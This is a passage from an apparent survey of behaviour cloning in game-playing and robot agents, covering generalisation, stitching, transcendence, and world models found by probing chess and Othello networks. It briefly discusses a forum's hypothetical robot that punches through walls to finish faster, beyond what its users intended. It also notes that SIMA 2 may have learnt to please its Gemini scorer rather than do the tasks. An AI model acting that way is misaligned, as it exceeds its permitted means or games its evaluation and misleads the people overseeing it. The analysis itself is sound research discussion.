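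A language model alone doesn't provide the skill either. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after the researchers had worked on the instructions. Cloning and a language model each did poorly without the other, and SIMA 2, which combined them, did much better. But SIMA 2 was also trained with reinforcement learning and examples of reasoning, so comparing it with its predecessor doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

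One of SIMA 2's successes shows how a language model can help an agent work out unfamiliar controls. In The Gunk, an adventure game outside its training, the player cleans up slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 read "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. To respond correctly, an agent cloned only from gameplay would need to have learnt from other games what such a prompt meant. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, although a researcher gave it instructions along the way.

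Minecraft is also a weaker test of generalisation for SIMA 2 than for its predecessor. SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft gameplay, but DeepMind expected Gemini to know the game's appearance and vocabulary from the internet. ASKA, first released in June 2024, is a better test. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in that game. It then practised there, with rewards based on a Gemini model's scores of its gameplay videos, and eventually passed every task. The same model's scores decided what counted as a pass, so the agent may partly have learnt to get high scores from that model rather than to do the tasks. In a second, more convincing experiment, the agent practised on tasks that Gemini proposed. It then followed a researcher's instructions as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than it had got before.

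### Agents from 2026

Several newer agents add reward after imitation, with large gains. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on recorded play, then used reinforcement learning in artificial games with randomly varied images and control effects. Luo and colleagues report that the training used 6,044 recordings and 16 artificial games, and that the agent succeeded in 38% of 300 Minecraft tasks, against 13% for the best rival. Ouyang and colleagues report that reward improved play well beyond the imitation stage, including outside the games used for reinforcement learning. Like ByteDance's swapped keys, the varied controls are meant to stop the agent from relying on habits by making those habits fail repeatedly.

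The evidence for transfer in Gamer is narrower because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it comes from new tasks in a familiar game. On two side quests that its developers had kept out of training, its success rate rose from 34% and 48% after the first stage of gameplay training to 80% and 84% after instruction training and reinforcement learning.

Their survey also covers an experiment by Yi and colleagues that relies on imitation and does test new games. A model with four billion parameters learnt from hand-written programs that played two or three browser games. In two other browser games, it completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, while the best rival methods managed 19 and 12. No method completed the second task in either game, because it couldn't be finished within the 100 steps allowed. The model got clearly further towards it than its rivals in Doodle Jump (39% against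 24%), but slightly less far in the other game. These results show zero-shot transfer, but only within a narrow family of simple games.

The largest such result comes from *Game2Player* (2026), which fine-tuned pretrained vision-language models on 307 hours of recorded play by programs and other models in 568 adapted web games. Luo and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average progress from 30% to 53% on *GameWorld* (2026), a separate benchmark that tests different agents using a common procedure. Unlike with NitroGen, the training data included no demonstrations of the test games, but the agents started with general knowledge of images and language.

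### Habits, recognition and aims

Motor habits seem to transfer best to new games. *Game2Player* compared training on recordings made by hand-written programs and by vision-language models. On GameWorld's unfamiliar games, training on the programs' recordings alone gave the best results, probably because they contain precisely timed key presses. The models' recordings were far more efficient on the developers' own benchmark, but that benchmark pauses the game and presents it in the same format as those recordings.

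Luo and colleagues summarise a study by Zhang and colleagues that found a similar pattern. The study tested 120 combinations of the amount of gameplay data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. Early in training, the models learnt to handle the controls, which helped them in many kinds of worlds. Later learning helped only in the training worlds and similar ones. More variety improved transfer to related worlds but did little for very different ones. This would explain why NitroGen's earlier training helped with combat and navigation but hardly at all with mechanics specific to one game.

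Visual recognition transfers less well to new games when an agent is trained on gameplay alone. The first SIMA had learnt what a campfire was in its training games, yet it struggled to find one in ASKA, where campfires look different. SIMA 2 looked around, saw something in the distance that it thought might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. The most likely reason for the difference is Gemini's broad training on images and language, although the two agents differ in other ways. That training also let SIMA 2 connect what it saw with its instructions. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red one.

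There is hardly any evidence that agents carry aims from the recordings into new games, because the tests supply the aims. Game-TARS received the rules as text, and SIMA 2 received an instruction for each task. NitroGen was tested on tasks in which the opening screen already suggests what to do, and it received demonstrations of the held-out games before the test. An agent can also do well in a new game without working out the game's aim, if the aim is the usual one. An agent cloned from a thousand games in which players attack monsters will attack monsters in the next one, and in most games that is the right thing to do.

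A better test would use two versions of an unfamiliar game that look the same at the start, one won by killing the monsters and the other by leaving them alive. A cloned agent with no instructions would have no reason to play the two differently at first. If it changed its play after seeing the score fall, it would be using the score to work out how to win. NitroGen could do this only if a falling score were visible in a single frame and players in its recordings had responded to falling scores. An agent with a longer memory would have a better chance, but it would still need to have learnt from the recordings that a falling score is a reason to try something else.

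## Can a cloned agent do something that no demonstration shows?

Suppose a cloned agent comes to a ditch that it can cross only by jumping, but no player in its recordings ever pressed the jump key. The key is in the action space, so the agent could press it, but the training objective makes this very unlikely.

### Actions that never occur in the recordings

For each action $k$, the network outputs a number $z_k$, called a logit. The program turns the logits into probabilities:

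$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

At each recorded step, training reduces the loss $-\log p_a$, where $a$ is the action the player took. Written out, this loss is $-z_a + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The slope of its second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the first term adds −1 only if $k$ is the player's action:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_a)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = a]$$

The player never jumps, so the slope for the jump logit is the current probability of jumping. This probability is always positive because the formula for $p_k$ can't produce zero. Training moves each logit against its slope, so every recorded step pushes the jump logit down.

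For example, say the network gives attacking a probability of 0.6, walking 0.3 and jumping 0.1, and the player attacks. The slopes are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If training subtracts these from the logits, the new probabilities are about 0.74, 0.18 and 0.07. (The probability of jumping can rise for a while if a more likely wrong action falls faster, but the best possible score still requires it to go to zero.)

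Training lowers the probability of pressing the key more slowly as that probability shrinks, so it never reaches zero. At a probability of one in 10,000 and 20 actions a second, the agent would press the key about seven times an hour. The presses would be random, and probably none would happen at a ditch.

Strictly, this argument covers only the recorded situations, which may not include the ditch. But the last layer usually adds a constant to each logit, and it adds the same constant in every situation. The slope of the loss with respect to the constant for jumping is also always positive, so training lowers this part of the jump logit at ditches too. The rest of the logit depends on the image and could happen to be high at a ditch, but nothing in the recordings would have taught the network that jumping gets a character across.

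### New combinations of buttons

However, an agent can press a combination of buttons that no demonstration shows if its network has a separate output for each button, as in the networks of Kanervisto and colleagues. Suppose that in some situation players jump 30% of the time and shoot 20% of the time, but never do both at once. Each output learns how often players press its button. The program then samples each button independently, so it presses both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

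| Buttons pressed | Players | Clone with independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 56% |
| Jump only | 30% | 24% |
| Shoot only | 20% | 14% |
| Both | 0% | 6% |

At 20 actions a second, the clone would choose the combination more than once a second, even though no player ever chose it. More training wouldn't help, because a network of this design can't learn that players avoid the combination. A network with one output for every combination could learn this, since training would push the probability of "both" towards zero.

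This is just an error, but independent outputs can also produce sensible new behaviour. Suppose players nearly always jump at ditches and shoot at zombies, but none met a zombie across a ditch. If each output still responds to its own cue with a probability of 0.9, the agent will jump and shoot at the same time with a probability of 0.81. The agent can do this without a goal because the two habits happen to be compatible.

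### Joining parts of different demonstrations

It is harder to judge whether a clone can produce a new sequence of familiar actions. Suppose a map has a village, a bridge and a castle. Half of the players start in the village, walk to the bridge and turn back. The other half start at the bridge and walk to the castle. To get from the village to the castle, a clone would have to combine the two kinds of demonstration.

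A clone that sees only the current frame often goes from the village to the castle, a route that no demonstration shows, but it isn't trying to reach the castle. At the bridge, the current frame doesn't show which group of players to copy, so the clone turns back half of the time and continues to the castle the other half. A clone with a memory isn't trying to reach the castle either, and it may get there less often, because its earlier frames show the village and every player who came from the village turned back.

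In goal-conditioned cloning, the agent receives the castle as an input. The training data contain the pairs village–bridge and bridge–castle, but never village–castle. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that this is why such agents fail to stitch. The start and the goal each appear in the data, but the network was never trained to choose an action for the two together. Recording more of the same players doesn't help, because the missing pair would still never appear. Many reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by working backwards from the goal. If the castle is worth reaching, then so is the bridge, and so the road from the village to the bridge is worth taking.

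Ghugare and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes. Each program that supplied demonstrations stayed in its own region, and the clones had to travel between regions. Two kinds of goal-conditioned clone, one of them a transformer (the type of network behind language models), struggled. Ten times as much data hardly improved the transformer's stitching, and extra layers had no effect. Clones had done well in an older set of mazes meant to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the pairs of start and goal used in that test already occurred in the training data.

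They also found a partial remedy, which is to change the goals attached to the recordings. Suppose a recorded player in the village steps towards the bridge, with the bridge as the goal. A program finds a moment in another recording when the player is close to the bridge, follows that recording forwards to the castle, and makes the castle the goal of the original step. The network now has an example of how to set off from the village for the castle. With this change, the simpler of the two clones did better on five of the six maze tasks.

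The agent still gets no reward, but the program joins the recordings before training starts. To do this, the program needs a way to measure how close two points are, and that measure can be misleading. For example, two points on either side of a thin wall are close together, but joining recordings there would teach the agent a route that doesn't exist.

Another approach changes how the network represents goals. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained robot policies to give similar internal representations to situations that follow one another in the recordings. If the castle's representation resembles the bridge's, an agent in the village given the castle as its goal will tend to head for the bridge, which it knows how to reach. The training substantially improved performance on tasks with several steps, without reinforcement learning or explicit planning.

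In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues had the network predict the representation of a randomly chosen later moment instead. On average, this did better than the other methods they compared on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks. In OGBench's stitching mazes, the demonstrations each cover at most 4 blocks, while the goal in a test can be up to 30 blocks away (*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, 2025). Both projects added something to the cloning objective, so they don't show that plain cloning would learn to stitch.

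Next-word prediction has a similar weakness. *ALPINE* (2024) studied models trained on written paths through a network of places. The models did not learn that one place could be reached from another when working this out required joining separate paths. According to *ALPINE*, learning such a connection would increase the training loss. The jump key has the same problem, since any probability the network gives to something the recordings never contain lowers its score.

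Larger clones might still be able to stitch. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then asked them to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Across this and a related test, enlarging the network that estimates the value of actions helped more than the choice of learning method, though performance still fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. These agents learnt by reinforcement learning and could practise on the board, so the result is only a hint about clones. But Ghugare and colleagues' test of size was modest, with at most 10 million recorded steps, compared with about 500 million frames in the scaling study by Yue and colleagues.

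### Asking for a higher score

The extra input can also be a score instead of a place. Return-conditioned cloning labels every recorded step with the total reward of its run, called the return. After training, the user asks for a high return. The reward is used only as a label, and the agent still learns to predict what the demonstrator did.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this produces with unlimited data:

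$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took action $a$ in situation $s$. The fraction is how often they achieved return $g$ after that action, divided by how often they achieved it overall. Suppose 80% of players at a fork go left, and 10% of them get a high score. The other 20% go right, and 60% of them get a high score. Overall, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of players get a high score. An agent asked for a high score therefore goes right with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 60%, three times as often as the players did.

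The agent can thus do better than the average player by copying the successful ones. But if no player ever took a particular action in that situation, $\beta$ is zero for that action, whatever the request.

The agent can also choose badly when returns depend on luck. Suppose one action always gives 0.9 points, while another gives 1 point a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Asked for 1 point, the agent always takes the second action, because only that action ever earned 1 point in the data, so it averages 0.1 points. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the method works if outcomes are nearly certain and the requested return is common enough in the data, but conclude that it can't stitch demonstrations together in general, even with unlimited data.

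Ghugare and colleagues tested this with demonstrations that each collected only one of two keys. The agent then had to achieve a return of two, which required both keys. Their change to the training labels helped here as well. Without such help, requesting a higher return than any demonstration achieved can worsen performance. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply.

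### Robots and new combinations of instructions

Robot experiments let researchers control exactly which combinations an agent has seen. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. The arm learnt by imitating a planning program, without reward. It processed images with a pretrained network, but its policy was trained from scratch.

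One version trained on only four tasks, which paired object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. It saw every object, container and button, and did well on those four tasks, but it almost never succeeded on the other 60. The three parts of the instruction always matched in training, so the arm could choose the container by looking at the object's number, which is another case of causal confusion.

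The arm generalised well with more varied training. In one comparison, success on unseen combinations rose from about 1% after training on 4 tasks to 24% after 8 and 82% after 16. Success on an unseen task depended largely on whether the arm had already seen each pair of its elements together (object and container, object and button, container and button). Wang and colleagues chose 16 tasks that together contain every such pair exactly once. An arm trained on these succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks, about the same as the 78.6% for an arm trained on all 64.

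For their most striking result, they gave the arm trained on four tasks one further demonstration of each of the 64. Success on the 60 tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%, much higher than for an arm trained from scratch on the same amount of data. This is good evidence that the arm already had the skills and hadn't learnt which instruction called for which skill. But the arm had by then seen each of the 60 tasks once, so the result with 16 tasks, rather than the 54.7%, measures performance on unseen combinations.

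A harder experiment required the arm to put two objects into different containers. The instruction specified a container only for the second object, so the arm had to plan one step ahead and keep that container free while placing the first. The arm made fewer mistakes on unseen tasks when its training covered more pairings of the first object with the second container. A policy that received only the current part of the instruction could not learn to keep the second container free, because it didn't yet know which container that was.

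Larger robot models that combine vision, language and action also often struggle with new combinations of familiar skills, as *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (2026) notes. The paper reports significant gains from training on automatically generated demonstrations of such combinations.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the company's own model. It reports that the model recombines skills to use new kitchen appliances, and that it folds laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. But the model is built on Gemma3, a pretrained language model, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Some of the recombination may therefore come from what Gemma3 learnt from text and images.

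### Doing better than the demonstrators

An agent can also surpass its demonstrators without doing anything new at any single step. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The networks never saw a board, were never told the rules and received no reward. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. With suitable settings, the 1000 and 1300 networks played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

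A cloned agent can outperform the players it copies through a kind of majority vote. Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move and six bad ones. Forty choose the good move, and ten choose each of the bad ones. A perfect clone that samples its moves in these proportions plays the good move 40% of the time, no better than the players. If it always takes the most likely move, it plays the good one every time, although most of the players chose a bad one.

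A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, allows anything in between. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the good move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and each bad move gets 0.1² = 0.01. The agent then plays the good move with a probability of 0.16 / 0.22, or 73%. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.001, where the agent almost always plays the most likely move.

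The vote only helps if the players' mistakes differ. If 40 players find the good move and the other 60 all make the same mistake, the agent makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the clone can't beat the best demonstrator if the temperature isn't lowered, assuming that all the demonstrators face the same positions equally often. Its expected result is then the average of theirs.

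In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average. Most of the gain came from a few positions where lowering it made a large difference. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

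The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer mistakes to cancel out, and they did find less variety in the positions common enough to measure. Alternatively, 1500 may be roughly the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. Training the same network on much stronger players would help decide between these explanations.

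Low temperatures can also harm performance, as they did for the game agents of Kanervisto and colleagues. In chess, each move is a separate decision, but a video-game agent decides many times a second. Suppose every player opens the inventory at some point within a two-second window, or 40 steps. At each step, only about one in 40 players opens it, so an agent that always takes the most likely action will never open it.

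In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging of errors from two other ways of surpassing the demonstrators. They tested all three on language models, using text about invented facts, written by simulated experts. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

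In skill selection, the model copies different experts on different topics. Suppose Ann succeeds at 90% of her mining tasks and 30% of her fights, while Ben succeeds at 30% of his mining tasks and 90% of his fights. Each averages 60% across the two activities. If 80% of the mining recordings come from Ann and 80% of the fight recordings come from Ben, a clone that copies them in proportion succeeds at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the tasks in each activity. This is higher than either player's average, even without a lower temperature, because each player appears more often in recordings of the activity they are good at. If Ann and Ben each supplied half of the recordings of both activities, the clone would succeed at only 60%.

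Skill generalisation, the third way, is the closest to stitching. For example, one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which country that place is in, but neither knows which country the person comes from. Abreu and colleagues gave the model practice questions that combined facts known to a single expert, then tested it on questions that combined facts from different experts. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple associations.

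The model got over 60% right when it first wrote down the intermediate fact, which reduces the problem to recalling two facts in turn. Similarly, the Minecraft agent of Lifshitz and colleagues built towers far more often when users first told it to gather the material.

None of this involves inventing a skill. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

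### The robot that punches through a wall

A participant in an online forum described how an imitator might go beyond its demonstrations. In the example, someone trains an AI on many people's attempts to steer a robot through an obstacle course, then asks it for a good performance. The participant argued that to predict good runs, the network may have to model somebody who chooses actions for their effects, and that it may do this by carrying out the same computation itself. On a new course where the robot is strong enough to break the walls, the AI might then make it punch through one to finish faster.

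The movements in this example could already appear in the demonstrations. If some demonstrators used the robot's arm to push barriers aside, the recordings contain something close to a punch, so the gradient argument doesn't rule out a punch. If nobody ever moved the arm, training has made arm movements unlikely in every situation.

There is less evidence that the agent could put a punch to this new use. It would have to connect the punch with a hole in the wall, and the hole with a shorter way to the finish. The cloned agents in Ghugare and colleagues' study struggled to connect two routes even though both were in the recordings. Here, the link between the punch and the hole may be missing, because no recording shows a wall breaking.

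Asking for a good performance doesn't supply that link, because return-conditioned cloning makes the actions of successful demonstrators more likely, and none of them succeeded by punching a wall. Return-conditioned agents tend to perform worse when asked for better results than any in the data, such as a time faster than the fastest recorded. Majority voting also makes the punch less likely, because it suppresses actions that only a few demonstrators took.

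After varied training, Wang and colleagues' robot arm carried out most of the combinations it had not seen. But its instructions named the object, the container and the button. Nobody would tell the robot on the obstacle course to punch the wall, so it would have to come up with that combination itself.

A cloned agent that punches through a wall could still be acting out of habit. Suppose the demonstrators broke through paper screens on some courses. The clone might treat a thin wall as another screen, and this would look like a clever shortcut to an observer. One could test for this by putting a second wall of the same kind beside the track, with nothing behind it. An agent that punches whatever looks like a screen would also punch that wall if it came close enough, but an agent whose goal is to reach the finish would have no reason to.

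The forum argument depends on the network predicting the effects of its actions, which none of these experiments tested. Even if the network does predict them, the argument implies that the agent will behave in new situations like the people it models. Most people would walk round the wall because they assume that breaking it is against the rules or don't want to damage the robot, so an accurate model of them would too. The agent becomes likely to punch the wall if the network has learnt that people try to finish quickly, but not why they leave walls standing. This could easily happen if none of the demonstrators in the recordings ever had the chance to break a wall.

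## Do networks trained by imitation model the world and look ahead?

The robot on the obstacle course would be punching through the wall in order to reach the finish only if its network predicted that the punch would make a hole and chose it for that reason. An agent that works this way can pursue a goal by means nobody demonstrated. Suppose Minecraft players always cross lava on a bridge of dirt, and elsewhere they sometimes pour water on lava, which turns it into rock. A cloned agent arrives at a lava lake with a bucket of water and no dirt. It can cross if it predicts what the water will do and chooses actions for their predicted results, but not if it has only learnt that players at lava lakes place dirt.

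A network could also do only part of this. It might keep track of the present situation without predicting what comes next, or make predictions that have no effect on its actions. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have looked inside networks, mostly ones that play board games, where the true position is always known. (There is also a study of attention in the Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues, but it bears more on which goal that agent follows.)

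### Probing and intervention

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small second model that tries to read a particular fact from them, as when Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a maze from a language model's activations. A linear probe for one square of a chessboard computes

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is a table of weights that the probe learns from positions where researchers know what is on the square. Softmax, the same formula that turns logits into action probabilities, produces $P$, which gives a probability for each possible content of the square, such as "empty" or "white pawn".

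An accurate probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but the probe may be computing much of that information itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

The network may also make no use of the information. To find out, researchers carry out an *intervention*: they alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. The simplest way is to add a multiple of some direction $d$:

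$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's score for "pawn here" is the first minus the second, which is 2. Adding −2 times the direction (1, −1) changes the activations to 1 and 3 and the score to −2, so the probe no longer indicates a pawn. If the network also stops proposing moves with that pawn, its choice of move depends on those activations.

### Othello-GPT

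In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network from scratch to predict the next move in Othello. Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. The network received each game as a list of squares, without a board or any rules. Because discs keep changing colour, it needed the whole list to work out the current position.

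One version learnt from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games. The researchers kept the rest for testing.

| Training | Illegal first choices | Squares misread by the best two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 25% |
| Championship games | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

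They altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for positions that no legal game can reach. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves, even for boards unlike any in its training.

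Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that they work well when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong quantity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models trained to predict Othello moves and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

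The version with the most accurate model of the board had learned to imitate moves that a program picked at random, so its demonstrator had no aim. A network can therefore learn to model its world without learning a goal.

### A chess model that estimates the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that interventions on the Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly. He suspected that this network had seen too few games, so he trained a new one on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The new network was trained only to predict the next character in the written record of moves, like the networks in *Transcendence* that outplayed their demonstrators.

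The larger of Karvonen's two networks, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe on its activations identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then edited the activations to delete a piece that the network was about to move, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept trying to move the piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal, though the edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

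The network had also learnt to estimate how good the players were. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network. To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations during play. The network played against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting.

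| Start of the game | Win rate, unaltered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Imitation explains the network's behaviour in the second row better than a goal of winning does. After 20 random moves, the game looks like one between beginners, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. The network then apparently predicted the weak moves that beginners would make, even though it was capable of better ones. An agent trying to win would have no reason to play below its ability just because the opening was poor.

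### Copying moves and predicting their value

A representation of the board describes only the current position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues compared networks that cloned moves with networks that predicted Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning, either for a position or for each move. The positions came from human games, but the cloned moves were Stockfish's, so those networks imitated a program that searches ahead. All the networks learnt from fixed examples, without playing for reward.

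| What a small network learnt to predict | Puzzles solved, data from a million games | Relative rating, equal number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | 83.3% | +252 |
| The value of a position | 77.5% | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 0 |

The first comparison favours move values, because a game provides about 30 times as many values as best moves. With equal amounts of data, the cloned network was still about 250 rating points behind the other two, so it would be expected to score about 19% against either.

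Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned network did worse than the value networks because a best move contains less information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the queen. They expect that training on Stockfish's full preferences among moves would close most of the gap. The value networks also got help when choosing a move. For the network that evaluates positions, a program outside the network looked one step ahead, generating the position after every legal move and picking the one that was worst for the opponent. The gap is therefore weak evidence that cloning can't teach a network about consequences.

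The largest network, which predicted move values, reached grandmaster level against people on Lichess, but it sometimes failed to finish games that it was winning. When several moves were nearly certain to win, it could start on one plan and switch to another at the next move, because it had no record of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish to choose among the winning moves. So even a network that predicts outcomes very well may lack the persistence that people expect of something pursuing a goal.

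A smaller version of this network also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. None of these tests shows whether the networks work out future moves internally or judge positions by their appearance.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search.

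This network's training data came from an earlier version of Leela, not from human games. The earlier version played against itself and searched ahead before each move. If the search spent 70% of its effort on a knight move, the new network learnt to give that move a probability of 0.7. It also learnt to predict who won. The training is similar in form to behaviour cloning, but the demonstrator was a search procedure guided by predictions of winning and losing.

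In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network outputs only the knight move. If it found that move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should contain something about the rook. (The network keeps separate activations for each square.)

Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They changed a small detail of each position so that the solution no longer worked as well, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations of a single square from the changed position into the original one. When they copied the destination square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, the average effect was enough to reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination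 and the square that had been changed, the most influential of the other squares would reduce it only to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection, a single number, to zero would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the destination of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a random network.

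These results are strong because the interventions and the probe identify the same squares. But they apply to difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it does consider several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between positions.

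The result makes it plausible that a cloned agent can learn to look ahead by imitating a demonstrator that does. It is less clear whether human recordings are enough. People also look ahead, but their moves vary more and include more mistakes. Leela's network also had the search's preferences among all the moves the search considered. Researchers have found planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban too, but those networks were trained by reinforcement learning.

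### When the network computes the right move and plays another

A network may also look ahead without the result determining what it does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the last step of the same Leela network to the activations of its earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move.

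They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as before. A probe could still identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on it still affected the probability of the winning move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

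Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour positions where the king and pieces are safe. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 that it had solved before.

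The training objective doesn't explain the wrong moves. On these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. More likely, the network learned to play cautiously because caution usually works in ordinary games, and it does the same in rare positions where caution loses the win. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the late layers do this, and they ran the interventions on only one network.

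A cloned agent could have the same problem. Suppose a probe showed that the Minecraft agent at the lava lake predicts that water will make a path. The agent might still walk away, because players in its recordings usually avoided lava. Evidence of look-ahead and tests of behaviour, such as blocking the usual route, therefore can't replace each other.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

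Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals, a model of its environment can be extracted from its behaviour, however the agent was trained.

In their setting, the agent receives a goal as input, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. By a model, they mean an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of this estimate satisfies

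$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door half the time, and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If it can do this for sequences of 11 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.32, and if it can do this for sequences of 101, the error is at most 0.1.

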